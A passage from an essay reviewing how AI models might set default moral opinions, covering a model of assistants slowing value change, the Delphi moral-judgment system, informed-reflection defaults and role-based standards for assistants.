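With Tomašev and colleagues' starting settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the lag is $40v$, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.4 increases the lag to $100v$, but the distance between the user and the assistant stays at $v/\lambda$ however strong the pull is. The assistant therefore seems to fit users as well as ever, and they have no reason to stop using it while both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

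Their model concerns personal assistants that learn from each user's own past, but it also fits one kind of public-opinion default. Suppose everyone faces the same conditions and uses an assistant that voices the average opinion from earlier surveys. Averaging the equations over the population then gives the same pair of equations, with $M$ as the assistant's record of the average. The developer could reduce the lag by running surveys more often, which raises $\lambda$. The formula doesn't apply directly to the majority default, because that default changes in jumps.

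Institutions can add to the delay if they follow public opinion. In an extended version of the model, laws and customs move towards the population's average values at a rate $\kappa$, and the whole society changes at a speed of

$$\frac{v}{1+\frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

If $\kappa$ equals $w$, society changes at half the speed $v$ when AI has no influence, and at a third of $v$ when $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$. Tomašev and colleagues call this effect double stagnation, because people and institutions hold each other back.

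They propose adaptive alignment as a remedy. The assistant would pull less strongly when a user's values were out of step with current conditions, and would update its record faster. In their simulations, users recovered from a sudden change much sooner with this approach. When the pull weakened but the record stayed out of date, the assistant pulled users back towards their old values once its influence returned.

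Using this method requires knowing where $E$ is, which no survey measures. The model treats movement towards $E$ as good by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that attachment to older values might protect people if a society began to give up human rights. An assistant that adapted to every shift in public opinion would have moved towards accepting interracial marriage as Americans did, but it would also move back if they did.

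### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built a model called Delphi to predict people's moral judgments. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from existing datasets. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, had supplied the judgments. A user typed in an action, and Delphi replied with a short verdict such as "it's rude".

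Delphi was often sensitive to context. It called killing a bear wrong, but accepted it if the aim was to save a child. On new examples from the same collection, its accuracy, measured by agreement with the crowdworkers, was 92.8 per cent, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. This result shows that a model can learn popular moral judgments, but not that those judgments are right.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was inconsistent and had pervasive biases. Some verdicts they present as successes are also strange. For example, Delphi described mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour as "rude", which understates the seriousness of the theft.

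Delphi's developers expected a model trained on a crowd's judgments to pick up the crowd's prejudices, so they included a dataset about social bias to reduce racism and sexism. Delphi therefore never followed popular opinion alone, because its developers had already decided that some common attitudes were wrong.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the main critique of Delphi, argues that averaging individual moral judgments leads to contradictions. It also denies that Delphi only describes what people think, and calls the system an inconsistent model of what people ought to do. Jiang and colleagues insist that their aim was strictly descriptive. That may have been their aim, but Delphi's replies were worded as verdicts, even though its training data could support only predictions about what people would say.

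Delphi had learned verdicts without a stated theory behind them, so other researchers had to infer one from its answers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examined which moral theory those answers fitted best. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) used Delphi's answers on controversial political issues in the United States to study how hard it is to align a model with a diverse population.

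### The average and the ideal

People may not judge what is acceptable by what is typical. Suppose people in a survey estimated the usual delay before a criminal trial at 20 weeks and the ideal delay at 8, but called 12 weeks reasonable. The delay they consider reasonable would then lie between the usual and the ideal.

An assistant that answered "20 weeks" to a question about reasonable delays would therefore be too tolerant by the public's own standards. It would come closer to those standards by blending what usually happens with what people think ought to happen. This criticism applies to imitating behaviour, though, not to repeating opinions. An assistant could match the public's judgment exactly by answering "12 weeks", and the public could still be wrong about how long a prisoner should wait. The example also concerns a quantity, and it isn't clear what would lie between the average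 and the ideal on a question like abortion.

### What people would think after reflection

Delphi's developers took their method from John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments. By 1971 he thought this wasn't enough. He argued that ethics sometimes has to change a principle to fit common judgments and sometimes has to reject a common judgment because it conflicts with justice. This suggests that an AI could instead default to the opinions people would hold if they were better informed and had thought harder.

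The difference could be large. Suppose 60 per cent of people support a ban, but a third of those supporters do so only because of a false belief. Support would fall to 40 per cent once they learned the truth, and an AI that defaults to the majority view would switch from supporting the ban to opposing it.

What people would think after reflection is still a fact about people, so this approach needs a moral premise too. "Careful, informed judgments are more likely to be right" is easier to defend than "common judgments are right". But Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that someone can be fully informed, reason well and still want to harm others. Some Americans who opposed interracial marriage in 1958 might have changed their minds after learning more about biology, but more information might have made no difference to those who were simply hostile.

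Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that not every change of values corrects a mistake. People may come to value different things after having a child or taking up an art, and neither set of values is better informed than the other. An assistant that tried to predict the result of reflection would have to decide which changes count as improvements.

Such a default would also be hard for outsiders to check. A developer could survey people before and after they studied an issue, but only for a few issues and a few people. For everything else, the developer would have to rely on a model's guess about what the public would think, and that guess might reflect the developer's own opinions.

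This approach relies heavily on public opinion, because it starts from people's present values and removes only those they would give up after learning or thinking more.

### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would start from the job an AI system does. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard because neither option is clearly better, it helps the person decide without claiming to know the answer. It also refuses to help one person harm another.

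On most contested moral questions, an assistant that met these standards would have no reason to voice the most popular view. When a client asks whether to leave her money to charity or to her children, a financial adviser's job is to explain what each choice would involve, not to tell her that most people choose their children.

The moral premise is that an AI system should meet standards that everyone with a stake in it could fairly agree to. Training already works partly this way. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, developers often ask raters which response is more helpful or truthful, rather than which one matches their opinions. The ratings are then evidence about a standard, and developers can correct them if the raters misjudge it.

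Role-based standards also protect better against mistaken majorities, but only if a majority doesn't write them. In 1838 a majority might well have decided that a good assistant should teach Black users to accept their exclusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would require standards that nobody could reasonably reject, so the excluded group could object. When real agreement is impossible, they suggest using the standards people would hypothetically agree to, but identifying those standards requires the same kind of guess as predicting what people would think after reflection.

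Written standards are easier to check than hypothetical opinions, because outsiders can read them and test whether an assistant complies. But they can also hold back moral change. In another version of their model, Tomašev and colleagues give every assistant a fixed set of values chosen by its developer. This pulls all users towards the same point and weakens the differences between communities, even when people have no influence on one another. A developer would need to revise its standards regularly and let people challenge them.

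This approach uses public opinion in several ways. People affected by an assistant help decide what a good one does, and their ratings show whether it succeeds. The assistant also has to know what people value so that it can explain a choice in terms that matter to the person making it. If a user asked whether eating meat is wrong, the assistant would give the main arguments on both sides and mention what share of people eat meat only if that helped answer the question.
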